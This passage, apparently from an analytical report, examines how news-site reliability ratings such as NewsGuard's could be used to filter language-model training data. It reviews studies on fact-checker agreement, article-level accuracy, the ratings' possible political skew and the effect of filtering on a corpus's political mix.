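Of the 93 articles from low-quality sites, 36 were false or misleading, 42 were true and 15 had no settled verdict. Many of the true ones were routine news, such as a governor leaving the presidential race or a fire on Russia's only aircraft carrier. Only one of the 62 mainstream articles was false or misleading. It was about arrests for starting Australia's bushfires, as were two of the false or misleading articles from low-quality sites that week.

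If we apply these rates to the earlier example, with low-rated sites still supplying a fifth of the articles, the filter would remove 86% of the false articles. The fact-checkers had not found about 61% of the removed articles false. The 86% is uncertain because it depends on a single false article among the 62 from mainstream sites. If those 62 were a random sample, the true error rate for mainstream sites could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 9%. At 9%, the filter would remove only about half of the false articles.

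The sample has other limits. The most popular story of the day isn't typical of a site's output, and the articles are now about seven years old. The groups don't match any rater's cut-off. The mainstream sites qualified by their readership, and they include Newsmax, which a filter would remove under any of the scores it has in Lin and colleagues' examples. One site, ijr.com, is on both the mainstream and the low-quality lists. The low-quality list also includes satire sites such as the Babylon Bee, which NewsGuard doesn't score. The study is evidence of a large accuracy gap between good and bad publishers, but it can't show whether accuracy drops at 60 points, or at 40 or 75.

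Sites labeled "low-quality" also vary widely in accuracy. The share of false or misleading articles ranged from 19% in the liberal group to 65% in the conservative one. These figures are not reliable error rates for left-wing and right-wing media as a whole, partly because the liberal group had only six sites.

Fact-checkers themselves often disagreed. They were unanimous on just over 45% of the articles, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.405. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

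κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Some of the "false or misleading" verdicts were therefore close calls. Aslett and colleagues also counted only the verdicts that would have stood if any one fact-checker had changed their mind, which left 31 of the 37 false or misleading articles. The gap between low-quality and mainstream sites doesn't depend on the other six, because even if all of them came from low-quality sites, 30 of those sites' 93 articles (32%) would still count as false or misleading.

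Other studies found similar disagreement. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers researched 207 articles that Facebook's systems had picked out, mostly because they looked doubtful, concerned civic or health topics, or were spreading widely. The fact-checkers all gave the same verdict on 49.3% of the articles and three different verdicts on 8.7%. Their accuracy scores correlated at 0.69 on non-political articles but only 0.56 on political ones. *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) used 135 newly published articles, all from low-quality sites. A single fact-checker in that study matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time, according to *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), by two of the same researchers. Some of the apparent error in site ratings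 is therefore disagreement among fact-checkers about the articles.

### Publisher labels as stand-ins for article labels

Researchers often label articles by their publisher, which works well enough for some purposes, such as comparing how often people share false articles. If one politician links to low-quality sites twice as often as another, and both pick similar articles from those sites, the first has probably shared about twice as many false articles. This comparison can be right even though the count of low-quality links greatly overstates the number of false articles.

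The same labels do badly at classifying individual articles. Calling every article from the low-quality sites false and every mainstream article true gets 96 of the 139 articles with a settled verdict in the New York University sample right, or 69%. Calling every article true gets 102 right, or 73%. The two rules differ only on the low-quality sites, so the first is more accurate only if more than half of those sites' articles are false, and in this sample 36 of 78 (46%) were.

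That doesn't make the label useless to a developer, because the two kinds of mistake may not be equally costly. The publisher label missed only one of the 37 false or misleading articles, while calling everything true missed them all. For a filter, what matters is whether a false article does enough damage to outweigh the accurate articles deleted with it. Deleting a site is worthwhile if

(harm of a false article) / (value of an accurate one) > (1 − p) / p

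If 39% of the filtered articles are false, filtering helps only if a false article does at least 1.6 times as much harm as an accurate article does good. If 10% are false, it has to do at least nine times as much. Article-level studies can measure the share of false articles, but only experiments on models can measure how much harm or good the text does.

Allen and colleagues call publisher ratings "too coarse to reliably classify article accuracy". They also object that readers distrust publishers they haven't heard of, so ratings based on public trust underrate accurate sites that are new or specialised. That objection applies less to raters such as NewsGuard, whose analysts examine the sites they rate.

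Their experiment also gives a rough idea of how much a publisher's name helps people judge an article once they can see part of it. They showed 1,128 Americans the headline and opening of 20 articles each, and gave half of them the publisher's web address as well. The address raised the correlation between the crowd's average scores and the fact-checkers' by only 0.03 to 0.06. With 26 people rating each article, a crowd that saw the address would score a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen untrue one 86% of the time, compared with 83% for a crowd that didn't. These readers could already get most of what they would learn from the name from the headline and opening. A professional rating might help more, since many participants presumably didn't recognise the obscure sites.

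### How many articles it takes to recognise a site

In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) instead tried to predict a site's Media Bias/Fact Check credibility rating from its articles. Their system was not told which site it was judging. The dataset has 25,141 articles from 300 sites, 100 each of low, medium and high credibility.

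Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, compared each article's claims with evidence from a Google search and checked the article for political bias, propaganda and headlines that misrepresented the text. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, then converted the verdicts on a site's articles into a rating for the site. This rating matched Media Bias/Fact Check's 88% of the time. A simpler method, prompting GPT-5.5 to rate the site based on up to five articles, matched it 59% of the time.

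The share of factual articles influenced the decision tree more than anything else. This is some evidence that Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility ratings follow the accuracy of what sites publish, even though the ratings also include points for traffic and political balance. The evidence would be stronger if the articles were a random sample. For 111 of the sites, they came from existing datasets on fact-checking and fake news, which probably contain a higher share of disputed stories than the sites normally publish.

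The system's errors came from sites with few articles. In one round of testing it misclassified 11 of 91 sites, including Fox News, Twitchy and Facebook, each of which had only one article in the dataset. The Fox News article was factual and neutral, so the system predicted high credibility for a site that Media Bias/Fact Check rates low. It made no errors on sites with at least eight articles, and Eldifrawi and colleagues recommend using more than eight articles per site.

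One accurate article is weak evidence against a site's low rating. If 30% of the site's articles are false, an article picked at random still has a 70% chance of being accurate. If eight random articles were all accurate, that would be stronger evidence, because the chance of it happening is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. A rating in effect summarizes many articles, so it is less reliable when applied to just one.

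The system also gave more weight to recent articles. An article's weight was 1 / (n + 1), where n is the number of years between it and the site's newest article. This raised accuracy from 83% to 88%, but it could cause errors. The site act.tv had one article from 2025 and four from 2016. The 2025 article had a weight of 1 and the others 0.1 each, so it made up 71% of the total. Llama misjudged that article, and the site's predicted rating rose from medium to high.

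The gain from recent articles suggests a problem for pretraining. A web corpus contains pages from many years, but a developer who licenses a list of ratings usually applies each site's current rating to all its pages. If recent articles best predict a site's current rating, that rating is probably a weaker guide to its old articles. A developer could instead match each page to the rating its publisher had when the page came out, if the rater keeps past ratings and the page has a reliable date.

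### Accurate articles that support misleading claims

An article can pass a fact-check, come from a site rated reliable, and still leave readers with a false belief. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (2025), Goel, Green and colleagues discuss the 2022 *Washington Post* headline "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". The headline was literally true, but people who also shared anti-vaccine articles from unreliable sites shared it disproportionately.

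A made-up example shows why the headline misleads. Suppose 900,000 people in a population of one million are vaccinated. If 2 in every 10,000 vaccinated people die, and 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated people die, there are 180 deaths among the vaccinated and 100 among the unvaccinated. Most of the dead were vaccinated, even though vaccination cut the risk of death by 80%. The newspaper later changed the headline.

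Goel and colleagues studied how common this is by examining links that a panel of more than 1.6 million American Twitter users posted between May 2018 and November 2021. They kept about 420,000 articles that at least 20 people had shared. They used NewsGuard's data to classify an outlet as "fake news" if it regularly published false content. They then looked for mainstream articles that the same people tended to share alongside fake news, after adjusting for each article's popularity. Articles in the top 1% by this measure formed the "co-shared" group, and articles from the same outlets outside the top 5% served as controls.

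Software reduced each article to short statements about who does what to whom, such as "vaccine cause shingles". The researchers compared these with statements that recurred in fake news or appeared in claims that fact-checkers had found false. Co-shared mainstream articles averaged 0.94 matching statements and the controls averaged 0.58. On average, matches made up 2.2% of the statements in a co-shared article and 1.3% of those in a control. After the researchers allowed for the political leaning of each article's audience, a co-shared article had about 1.24 times a control's odds of containing a match. The difference also held among outlets that NewsGuard considers trustworthy.

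The differences are modest, and a match doesn't mean that an article is misleading. Goel and colleagues treat the 0.58 in the control articles as background noise, since reporters covering the same events use similar words. They also don't claim that the extracted statements are false. Their case studies are easier to interpret. In 2020, people promoting claims of election fraud shared a 2012 *New York Times* article headlined "As More Vote by Mail, Faulty Ballots Could Impact Elections". People who shared vaccine-related fake news also shared a *Washington Post* report that three-quarters of the people infected in a Massachusetts outbreak were vaccinated. Of the newspaper's 444 vaccine articles in the data, it ranked second in shares among this group.

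Stories like these may do more to change people's minds than outright falsehoods, because far more people see them. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) combined experiments on how vaccine stories affect readers with data on how many Facebook users saw each story. Per view, stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation reduced people's intention to get vaccinated more than unflagged stories did. But unflagged stories that encouraged scepticism had an estimated 46 times as much effect in total. They included mainstream reports of rare deaths after vaccination, which were among the most viewed stories on Facebook.

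A filter based on source ratings would keep nearly all of this material, as would a perfect fact-checker who looked only for false statements. It isn't obvious that a filter should remove it, because the *Washington Post* and *New York Times* articles contain useful facts, and a model given the full text also gets the context that many social media users skip. The two studies concern people sharing and reading links, so they don't show that a model trained on the same articles would draw the misleading conclusion.

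### Sites with more than one kind of content

A rating is least informative when a site's reliability varies with the kind of content, for example by subject. Aslett and colleagues repeated their procedure on eight days in May and June 2020 using only articles about Covid-19. Of the 24 articles from low-quality sites, 13 were false or misleading, compared with none of the 16 from mainstream sites. The change was greatest on low-quality sites with no clear political leaning, where false or misleading articles went from 10 of 31 in the general sample to 7 of 8. The samples are small and come from different months, but the results fit the idea that some sites cover ordinary news adequately and medicine very badly. A developer could use a stricter cut-off for health pages than for sport.

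Low-rated sites may also carry reports from agencies such as Reuters or the Associated Press, which many publishers reprint word for word. Deleting a poor site's copy loses almost nothing if a better site's copy stays in the dataset, which depends on whether the pipeline filters sites before or after it removes duplicates. Olmo 3 applies its blocklist first, so the better site's copy would remain. If a pipeline removed duplicates first and kept the poor site's copy, the site filter would then delete the only copy left.

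Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) note in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* that low-quality sites often reuse each other's stories. When a copied story is false, a domain filter has an advantage over article-by-article checking, because it can remove every copy on a listed site without anyone having to recognise the claim.

Opinion pages can cause the opposite problem by putting weak arguments on a well-rated site. A site can get full marks from NewsGuard while publishing one-sided columns that are clearly labeled as opinion. One of Goel and colleagues' examples is an opinion piece in *The Hill* that argued voting by mail "would create chaos and distrust", citing some research on fraud and ignoring the rest. A training pipeline may discard the label when it extracts the text, but this article's web address contains the word "opinion",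 and a developer could use such addresses to treat a site's columns separately from its news.

A single rating makes little sense for a platform with many authors. Medium hosts essays by anyone who opens an account, and Facebook hosts posts by billions of people. Eldifrawi and colleagues included both as ordinary domains, with four articles from Medium and one from Facebook, and their system misjudged both. NewsGuard more sensibly leaves such platforms unscored, but a developer then needs another way to judge the pages, such as rating individual accounts.

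### Checking the articles themselves

Even if site ratings are too coarse, paying people to check each article instead would be far too expensive. Aslett and colleagues paid each fact-checker $10 per article, so five verdicts on one article cost $50. At that price, checking the 9.7 billion web documents left after Olmo 3's filtering would cost $485 billion.

Crowds are cheaper than professional fact-checkers, but studies differ on how well they match professional verdicts. In the Facebook sample, Allen and colleagues found that a small, politically balanced crowd agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Godel and colleagues' crowds did worse. According to Sanderson and Tucker, randomly chosen crowds matched the professional verdict less than 63% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a single fact-checker. Machine learning raised the best result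 to 68%. Godel and colleagues used only very recent articles from low-quality sites, while many of the Facebook articles were months or years old. Godel and colleagues' conditions are therefore closer to those of a filter for fresh news from doubtful sites.

Language models could check articles at much larger scale. In Eldifrawi and colleagues' system, Llama 3.3's factuality verdicts correlated at 0.89 with the majority view of three human annotators. Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024, and current models should do better. Running a model with web searches on every page of a corpus would still be slow and costly, so a developer might use site ratings to decide which articles to check.

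In the invented corpus of 10,000 articles, this would mean checking only the 2,000 from low-rated sites. A checker that was right 90% of the time on both true and false articles would delete 540 of the 600 false articles among them and 140 of the 1,400 accurate ones. The remaining corpus would be 2.4% false, compared with 2% after deleting the sites outright, but it would keep 1,260 accurate articles that the domain filter would have deleted.

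In five experiments, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues found that people who searched online to evaluate a false article became more likely to believe it. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search made them 5.7 percentage points (19%) more likely to call a false article true. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites, often because reliable outlets hadn't covered the claim. An automated checker that searches the web could face the same lack of reliable coverage, so it would still need some measure of source reliability to weigh its evidence.

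## Are the ratings politically skewed?

Right-leaning news sites get much lower ratings on average than left-leaning ones. Much of the gap probably reflects what the sites publish, but existing studies can't show that all of it does.

Lühring and colleagues compared NewsGuard's scores by political orientation. About a third of the sources in the database have a political orientation label, and most of those are American. Left-leaning sources averaged 60.6 points out of 100, and right-leaning sources averaged 26.4. In Germany and Austria, left-leaning sources scored nearly twice as high as right-leaning ones, according to the Complexity Science Hub. The orientation labels seem sound, since they matched the researchers' own coding and Media Bias/Fact Check's labels 83% of the time.

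The size of the gap depends on which outlets one counts. The Washington Examiner's *Media ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias* reported that the Media Research Center, a conservative press-monitoring group, found average scores of 91 for left-leaning outlets and 66 for right-leaning ones. The Center's list included widely read outlets such as USA Today on the left and Fox News on the right, while NewsGuard's full database also contains many small partisan sites. The average right-leaning outlet scores above NewsGuard's cut-off of 60 on the Center's list but far below it in the full database. Scores also vary widely within each group. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization*, a 2025 study of search results, found left-leaning and right-leaning sources at every level of NewsGuard's scale, though the right-leaning ones tended to score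 lower.

### Three explanations for one gap

Right-leaning sites in the database may simply publish more falsehoods. If so, people who check individual claims should find more false ones on those sites, and raters of any politics, including conservatives, should give the same sites low ratings.

The gap could also arise because the criteria reward the habits of established newsrooms, such as naming authors, issuing corrections and separating opinion from news. A small or new site may do none of this and still be accurate. If so, the gap should shrink among sites of similar size and age, and small left-wing sites should also get low ratings.

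Raters may also judge the same conduct differently depending on a site's politics. Two sites with equally bad records would then get different scores, and the gap should narrow when people from both parties do the rating.

A difference in averages fits all three. NewsGuard's score is a sum of points, so the gap between left and right is

gap = sum over all criteria of wₖ × (Lₖ − Rₖ)

where wₖ is the number of points for criterion k, and Lₖ and Rₖ are the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning sites that pass it. Rₖ could be low because the sites behave badly, or because analysts are quicker to fail them.

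The four transparency criteria are worth 25 points together, so they can explain at most 25 points of the 34-point gap between left-leaning and right-leaning sites. At least nine points must come from the credibility criteria. Two of those, on corrections and on separating news from opinion, also concern newsroom habits, so differences in those habits could still explain the gap.

Sites that fail one criterion also tend to fail others. Lühring and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9 between publishing false content and using deceptive headlines. A site that fails both criteria loses 32 points, nearly as much as the gap. Dishonest sites may do both, or analysts who have caught a site in a falsehood may read its headlines less charitably.

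The Complexity Science Hub titled its press release "Study Finds No Bias Against Conservative News Outlets", which goes further than the evidence. Lühring says more cautiously that bias "seems unlikely" because the United States has so many right-wing sources that ignore professional editorial practices. But such sites would score badly whether or not those practices are a fair test of accuracy. The researchers also examined the concern that NewsGuard is selective about which conservative sites it rates, and found that the sites missing from its database did not lean systematically to either side.

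### Ratings by ordinary people

If liberal journalists' preferences caused the whole gap, it should disappear when ordinary people from both parties rate the sites. For *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked 1,010 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 970 through Lucid, a survey marketplace, how familiar they were with 60 news sites and how much they trusted them. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the average trust ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

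Republicans and Democrats each trusted an outlet from the other side more than one from their own. CJR, a magazine about journalism, reported that Republicans in the Lucid sample gave CNN 0.34 on a trust scale from 0 to 1 and Breitbart 0.27. Democrats gave Fox News 0.34 and Crooks and Liars, a liberal site, 0.19.

In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 presidential election. Half had shared a hashtag supporting Biden and half one supporting Trump. The Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites (Mosleh, 2024, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*). This was true whether eight fact-checkers or politically balanced groups of lay people judged the quality. The result also held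 with ratings from Republicans alone, according to MIT Sloan. Mosleh and colleagues found similar patterns in seven other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. The Twitter users weren't a representative sample of Americans, and the study didn't measure how accurate each site is.

The Republican ratings are the most useful part of this evidence because Republicans have no obvious partisan reason to mark down conservative sites. Liberal bias among professionals therefore can't be the whole reason fringe right-wing sites score below mainstream ones.

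But lay ratings are a much weaker test of whether raters favour established newsrooms, because the public may favour them too. When Pennycook and Rand left out ratings from people who didn't know a site, the crowd did much worse. Part of its apparent skill therefore came from distrusting unfamiliar sites, which is sensible when many of them are fake but penalises new sites that are accurate.

The choice of sites also makes the correlation of 0.90 look more informative than it is. Two-thirds of the 60 sites were hyperpartisan or fake. Suppose that both the crowd and the fact-checkers give the 20 mainstream sites an average of 0.6 and the other 40 an average of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group, and that their ratings within each group are unrelated. The difference between the groups contributes a variance of (1/3) × (2/3) × 0.5² ≈ 0.056, and the spread within them adds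 0.01. The correlation is then 0.056 / 0.066, or about 0.85, even though the two sets of raters agree only on which sites are mainstream. MIT News similarly concluded that crowds would be good at marginalizing false stories but less good at agreeing on the best sources.

Partisans disagree a good deal about those mainstream sources. Pew Research Center's (2025) survey on 30 major American news sources found Democrats much more likely than Republicans to trust many of them, including ABC, CBS, NBC, CNN, MSNBC and PBS. Crowd scores for these outlets would therefore depend heavily on how many people from each party took part. A crowd might identify invented news fairly well whatever its political make-up and still be unable to give a neutral rating of CNN.

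Lay people do not always agree with the professionals. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), 50 Italians judged the reliability of Italian news sites. They chose five criteria, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a yes-or-no verdict. On the 27 sites in the main comparison, their verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The study was small, and single verdicts are noisier than averages over hundreds of people. Still, the result suggests that the American crowds did well partly because they knew the sites' reputations, which few people could work out from a homepage.

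### Misleading posts without professional raters

Among studies that don't rely on professional fact-checkers, the clearest evidence that the right shares more falsehoods comes from posts rather than sites. X users can write a "Community Note" on a post they think is misleading, but X shows the note only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) analysed 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024.

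Republicans wrote 60% of the posts on which someone proposed a note, which could just mean that more Democrats propose notes. But notes on Republican posts also passed the cross-party vote more often, at a rate of 10.4% compared with 6.8% for notes on Democratic posts. In total, 13,658 notes on Republican posts passed, 2.3 times the 5,911 on Democratic posts. The imbalance was largest for health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the flagged posts, and smallest for the economy, where they wrote 64%.

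Democrats wrote the larger share of a random sample of 474,394 posts, so Republicans did not post more in general. The comparison doesn't account for how many people saw each post, though, and widely seen posts presumably attract more notes. It also doesn't measure how accurate conservative news sites are, since many of the flagged posts may not have linked to any.

Two other findings support this. In the New York University sample, low-quality conservative sites had a much larger share of false or misleading articles than low-quality liberal ones. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, a study of how well people tell true news from false, cites earlier research in which more than 90% of articles on "fake news" sites before the 2016 American election were pro-Trump. The political slant of fake news may have changed since then, partly because people who invent stories for money write for whatever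 audience will read them.

*Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* also found the gap between the parties using a second list, compiled without NewsGuard but still based on professional raters' judgments. Sites rated untrustworthy on that list received 11.3% of Republican politicians' links in 2020 to 2022, and 0.3% of Democrats'. The two sets of ratings agreed closely on the 1,677 sites they shared, with a score of 0.84 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. A quirk of NewsGuard is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but an outlook shared by professional raters still could.

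*Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) found that the right shared lower-rated media than the left in the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, France and Italy. This seems to weaken explanations based purely on American politics, but NewsGuard's criteria could still explain the pattern because NewsGuard supplied the ratings for all six countries.

### China Daily and Newsmax

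One conservative argument against NewsGuard is that it rates Chinese state media above some conservative American outlets. The Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*, from June 2026, points out that China Daily, a newspaper owned by the Chinese state, scores 44.5, while the conservative American outlet Newsmax scores 20. China Global Television Network, which NewsGuard itself describes as a mouthpiece of the Communist Party, also scores 44.5. The Federalist scores 17.5 and One America News Network scores 22.5.

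Nearly all of the difference between China Daily's score and Newsmax's comes from one pass-or-fail judgement. China Daily passes the 22-point criterion on false or egregiously misleading content, and Newsmax fails it. Without those 22 points, China Daily would score 22.5, which is 2.5 more than Newsmax.

Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, told the Free Beacon that China Daily did not publish false claims often enough to fail on that measure, while Newsmax did. NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it. Skibinski conceded that China's control over information may therefore hide some falsehoods, but thought this was better than guessing. NewsGuard also warns readers that China Daily generally fails to maintain basic standards of accuracy.

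The concession means that the criterion measures provable falsehoods, so a newspaper can score better when its government stops anyone from collecting the proof. An American outlet that covers American politics has thousands of reporters around it who can prove it wrong. Gene Hamilton of America First Legal, a conservative legal group, suggested not rating Chinese outlets at all. This would be a modest change, because NewsGuard already leaves some kinds of site unscored.

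The comparison is weaker as evidence of bias against conservatives, because the two publishers work under such different conditions that it doesn't test whether NewsGuard treats similar conduct the same way. A better test would compare Newsmax with a left-wing American site that had published as many false claims. Skibinski called the selection of sites cherry-picking, and the Free Beacon acknowledges that Fox News scores 20 points higher than MSNBC. In a 2024 letter responding to an American regulator, NewsGuard listed more than a dozen conservative brands that it rates as credible, including RedState, the Daily Caller and the Western Journal, and said that the Washington Examiner outscored the New York Times. These examples show that NewsGuard doesn't fail every conservative site, but it could still deduct some points for conservative politics, since a site that deserved 85 points and lost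 10 would still count as credible.

The Free Beacon's own rating better illustrates how a small penalty could arise. It scored 80 out of 100, and 12.5 of the 20 points it lost were for publishing conservative views without disclosing a conservative perspective. The rule applies to both sides, but analysts may not notice a perspective they share. The Free Beacon also counted 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who had donated to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and six who had donated to Republicans. That imbalance is a reason to check for uneven scoring, though it isn't evidence of it.

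The China Daily comparison makes no difference to a filter with a cut-off of 60, because every site compared except Fox News scores below 60. It would matter to a developer who sampled pages in proportion to their site's score, because China Daily's pages would then appear 2.2 times as often as Newsmax's. A study in *Nature* found that Chinese state-controlled media already enters AI training data and can influence how models answer questions about China (reported in Fortune, 2026). A developer could apply a separate rule to state propaganda, as NewsGuard does in its own chatbot, which requires a score of at least 60 and also excludes sites that hostile foreign governments run.

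### The objection from the left

Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues object to Media Bias/Fact Check for nearly the opposite reason. They think its scores encode "hegemony", meaning the ideas that a ruling class has made to seem like common sense. They object less to its method than to where that method places the political center.

Economic views make up 35% of the site's political bias score, on a scale from communism to unregulated capitalism, with "centrism" at zero. Zero marks a particular economic policy, a balance between regulation and corporate influence, rather than a neutral point, and a source loses credibility points as it moves away from zero. An outlet that thinks both major parties are wrong about the economy could report every fact correctly and still lose points for its opinion. The bias score is also based only on what an outlet publishes. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues point out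 that it leaves out finances and governance, so an outlet that never investigates its owners' businesses could still count as balanced.

They add that Media Bias/Fact Check gives its lowest press-freedom label to 12 of the 13 countries they list as having strained or hostile relations with the United States. On a scale from 0 to 4, NATO countries average 3.1 and other countries 2.0. This is weaker evidence than the rubric, because the scores come mainly from Reporters Without Borders and Freedom House, and a country such as North Korea would get a very low score from anyone who measured press freedom honestly.

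Critics on the left and right both think that "reliable" partly means "close to the respectable press", which is the explanation based on newsroom habits. If they are right, outsiders on the left should score low too, and there is some sign that they do. NewsGuard's average for left-leaning sources is barely above its cut-off, and the eight fact-checkers gave the progressive site Common Dreams a score near zero. The right-leaning average is so much lower that newsroom habits can explain the gap only if far more of the right's sites lie outside the established press. That is plausible in the United States, but it would also be true if many of those sites were set up to publish things that established newsrooms wouldn't.

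One possible remedy is to draw the criteria from a wider group of people. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) did this by observing how politically diverse lay people and journalists judge whole sites. Such criteria are harder to dismiss as one profession's preferences, but raters would still have to apply them evenly.

### Ratings made by language models

Language models can rate thousands of sites cheaply, and they have none of the journalism jobs or political donations that could suggest bias in a human rater. Loru and colleagues tested six models on 2,286 English-language news sites, of which NewsGuard had rated 1,188 as reliable and 1,098 as unreliable. They gave each model the text of a site's homepage and asked it to classify the site as reliable or unreliable, without defining either term.

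The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites, of which GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The same two models also rated as unreliable about three-quarters of the sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as medium in credibility.

To compare groups fairly, Loru and colleagues repeatedly drew 40 sites from each combination of political orientation and NewsGuard rating. Among sites that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The comparison counts these rejections as mistakes because it treats NewsGuard's ratings as correct, but conservatives accuse NewsGuard of bias. If NewsGuard is too hard on the right, the models add to that skew. They could be correcting a skew only if NewsGuard were too lenient towards the right, which few of its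 critics would suggest.

The models' explanations give some idea of the cause. Loru and colleagues asked the models which keywords on each homepage had influenced their verdict. For unreliable sites these included "trump", "biden" and "deep state", and right-leaning terms appeared mostly with unreliable sites. A model that has seen such words alongside conspiracy theories in its training data may treat ordinary conservative political coverage as a warning sign. The researchers think this is more likely than a partisan preference.

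Models also seem to rate outlets partly by reputation. When Loru and colleagues gave them only a site's address, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 and GPT-4o mini 0.77 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. With the full homepage, Gemini scored 0.86 and GPT-4o mini only 0.79. Much of a model's rating may therefore come from what its training text says about the outlet, including the views of professional raters and rival newspapers.

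In the Italian experiment, the problem remained even when Gemini 2.0 Flash worked more carefully by choosing criteria, fetching pages and scoring each criterion separately. It identified every site that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but it also rejected 77% of the sites that human participants had judged reliable. Its priorities were closer to a professional rater's checklist than to a reader's judgement, since it nearly always put transparency about ownership among its three most important criteria and people rarely chose it.

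These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more accurate. But better agreement with NewsGuard would not show that a model's ratings are politically neutral, because a model that matched NewsGuard perfectly would also have its skew. Researchers could learn more by giving a model the same article under a conservative and a liberal outlet's name, then reversing the political side of the story while keeping the quality of the evidence the same. They could also run this test on human analysts. None of the studies above did, so they can't measure how unequally raters judge the same conduct.

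### The political mix of a filtered corpus

Even if every rating were fair, filtering a corpus would change its political mix if one side had more unreliable sites. David Rand, who worked on the Twitter study, makes the same point about social media, where he says even a neutral policy against low-quality news would sanction conservatives more often.

Let r be the share of partisan pages that come from right-leaning sites, and let kᴿ and kᴸ be the average weight that a page from each side has after filtering. The right's new share is

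r × kᴿ / (r × kᴿ + (1 − r) × kᴸ)

The table starts with equal numbers of pages from each side. The pass rates in the deletion row are invented, because an average doesn't show how many sites meet a cut-off. The other rows use the averages given earlier and assume that low-scoring sites publish as many pages as high-scoring ones.

| Use of the ratings | Weight, left | Weight, right | Right's share afterwards |
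|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Delete below 60, if 60% of left and 25% of right pages pass | 0.60 | 0.25 | 29% |
| Sample in proportion to score, NewsGuard's full database | 0.606 | 0.264 | 30% |
| Sample in proportion to score, Media Research Center's list | 0.91 | 0.66 | 42% |
| Half fixed weight, half score, NewsGuard's full database | 0.803 | 0.632 | 44% |

Sampling in strict proportion to NewsGuard's scores shifts the mix about as much as deleting sites below the invented cut-off, so reweighting isn't always gentler than deletion. The last row shows a milder version, in which even a site with no points keeps half its weight. The real effect would depend on which outlets supply most of the text. If large newspapers and broadcasters dominate the corpus, the shift may be closer to the one in the Media Research Center's row.

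People can also blame a cut-off for a skew that has another cause. The Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Released An AI ‘Fact-Checker.’* tested NewsGuard's chatbot and found that it mostly cited liberal outlets on controversial subjects. In an answer about the number of sexes, the chatbot cited an essay in the Huffington Post, which has 87.5 points, and omitted an opposing article in the Wall Street Journal, which has 100. Both sites clear the cut-off, so the Journal's rating didn't exclude its article. Skibinski said that paywalls may keep the chatbot from reading some pages.

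A developer could restore the original political balance by sampling the surviving conservative pages more often. In the deletion row, 250 of every 1,000 right-leaning pages survive and 600 of every 1,000 left-leaning ones, so using each right-leaning page 2.4 times as often would make the split even. The model would then learn conservative arguments from a narrower set of publishers, such as *National Review* and the *Washington Examiner*, and would train on their articles repeatedly. It would train on less material from populist outlets that disagree with those publishers.

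An even split between left-leaning and right-leaning sources is a political choice, and so is accepting whatever mix the filter produces. The unfiltered web isn't neutral either, because its balance depends on which side publishes more pages.

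## How training corpora already favour some sources over others

Training corpora favour some sources over others even without reliability ratings. Developers block millions of web addresses, collect pages linked in Reddit posts that users upvoted, include Wikipedia more than once and keep text that resembles sources they consider good. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that filtering reduced the Common Crawl text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, from 45 terabytes in compressed form to 570 gigabytes, little more than 1% of the original.

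Reliability ratings seem to have played almost no part in choosing which sources training corpora favour. Matt Skibinski of NewsGuard told the Free Beacon that AI companies license only NewsGuard's data on Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, not its ratings of domestic news sites.

### Blocklists and repeated sources

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a web corpus whose developers started from a blocklist of about 4.6 million domains, originally meant for universities. Almost 99% of the entries are adult sites. The others include phishing, dating and gambling sites, and 390 sites that promote hate or racism.

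The developers used no category for false news, but the list may offer one now. The source code of OpenWrt, free software for internet routers, includes "fakenews" among the categories of what appears to be the same list. A developer who used that category would be adopting a source rating made by whoever maintains the list.

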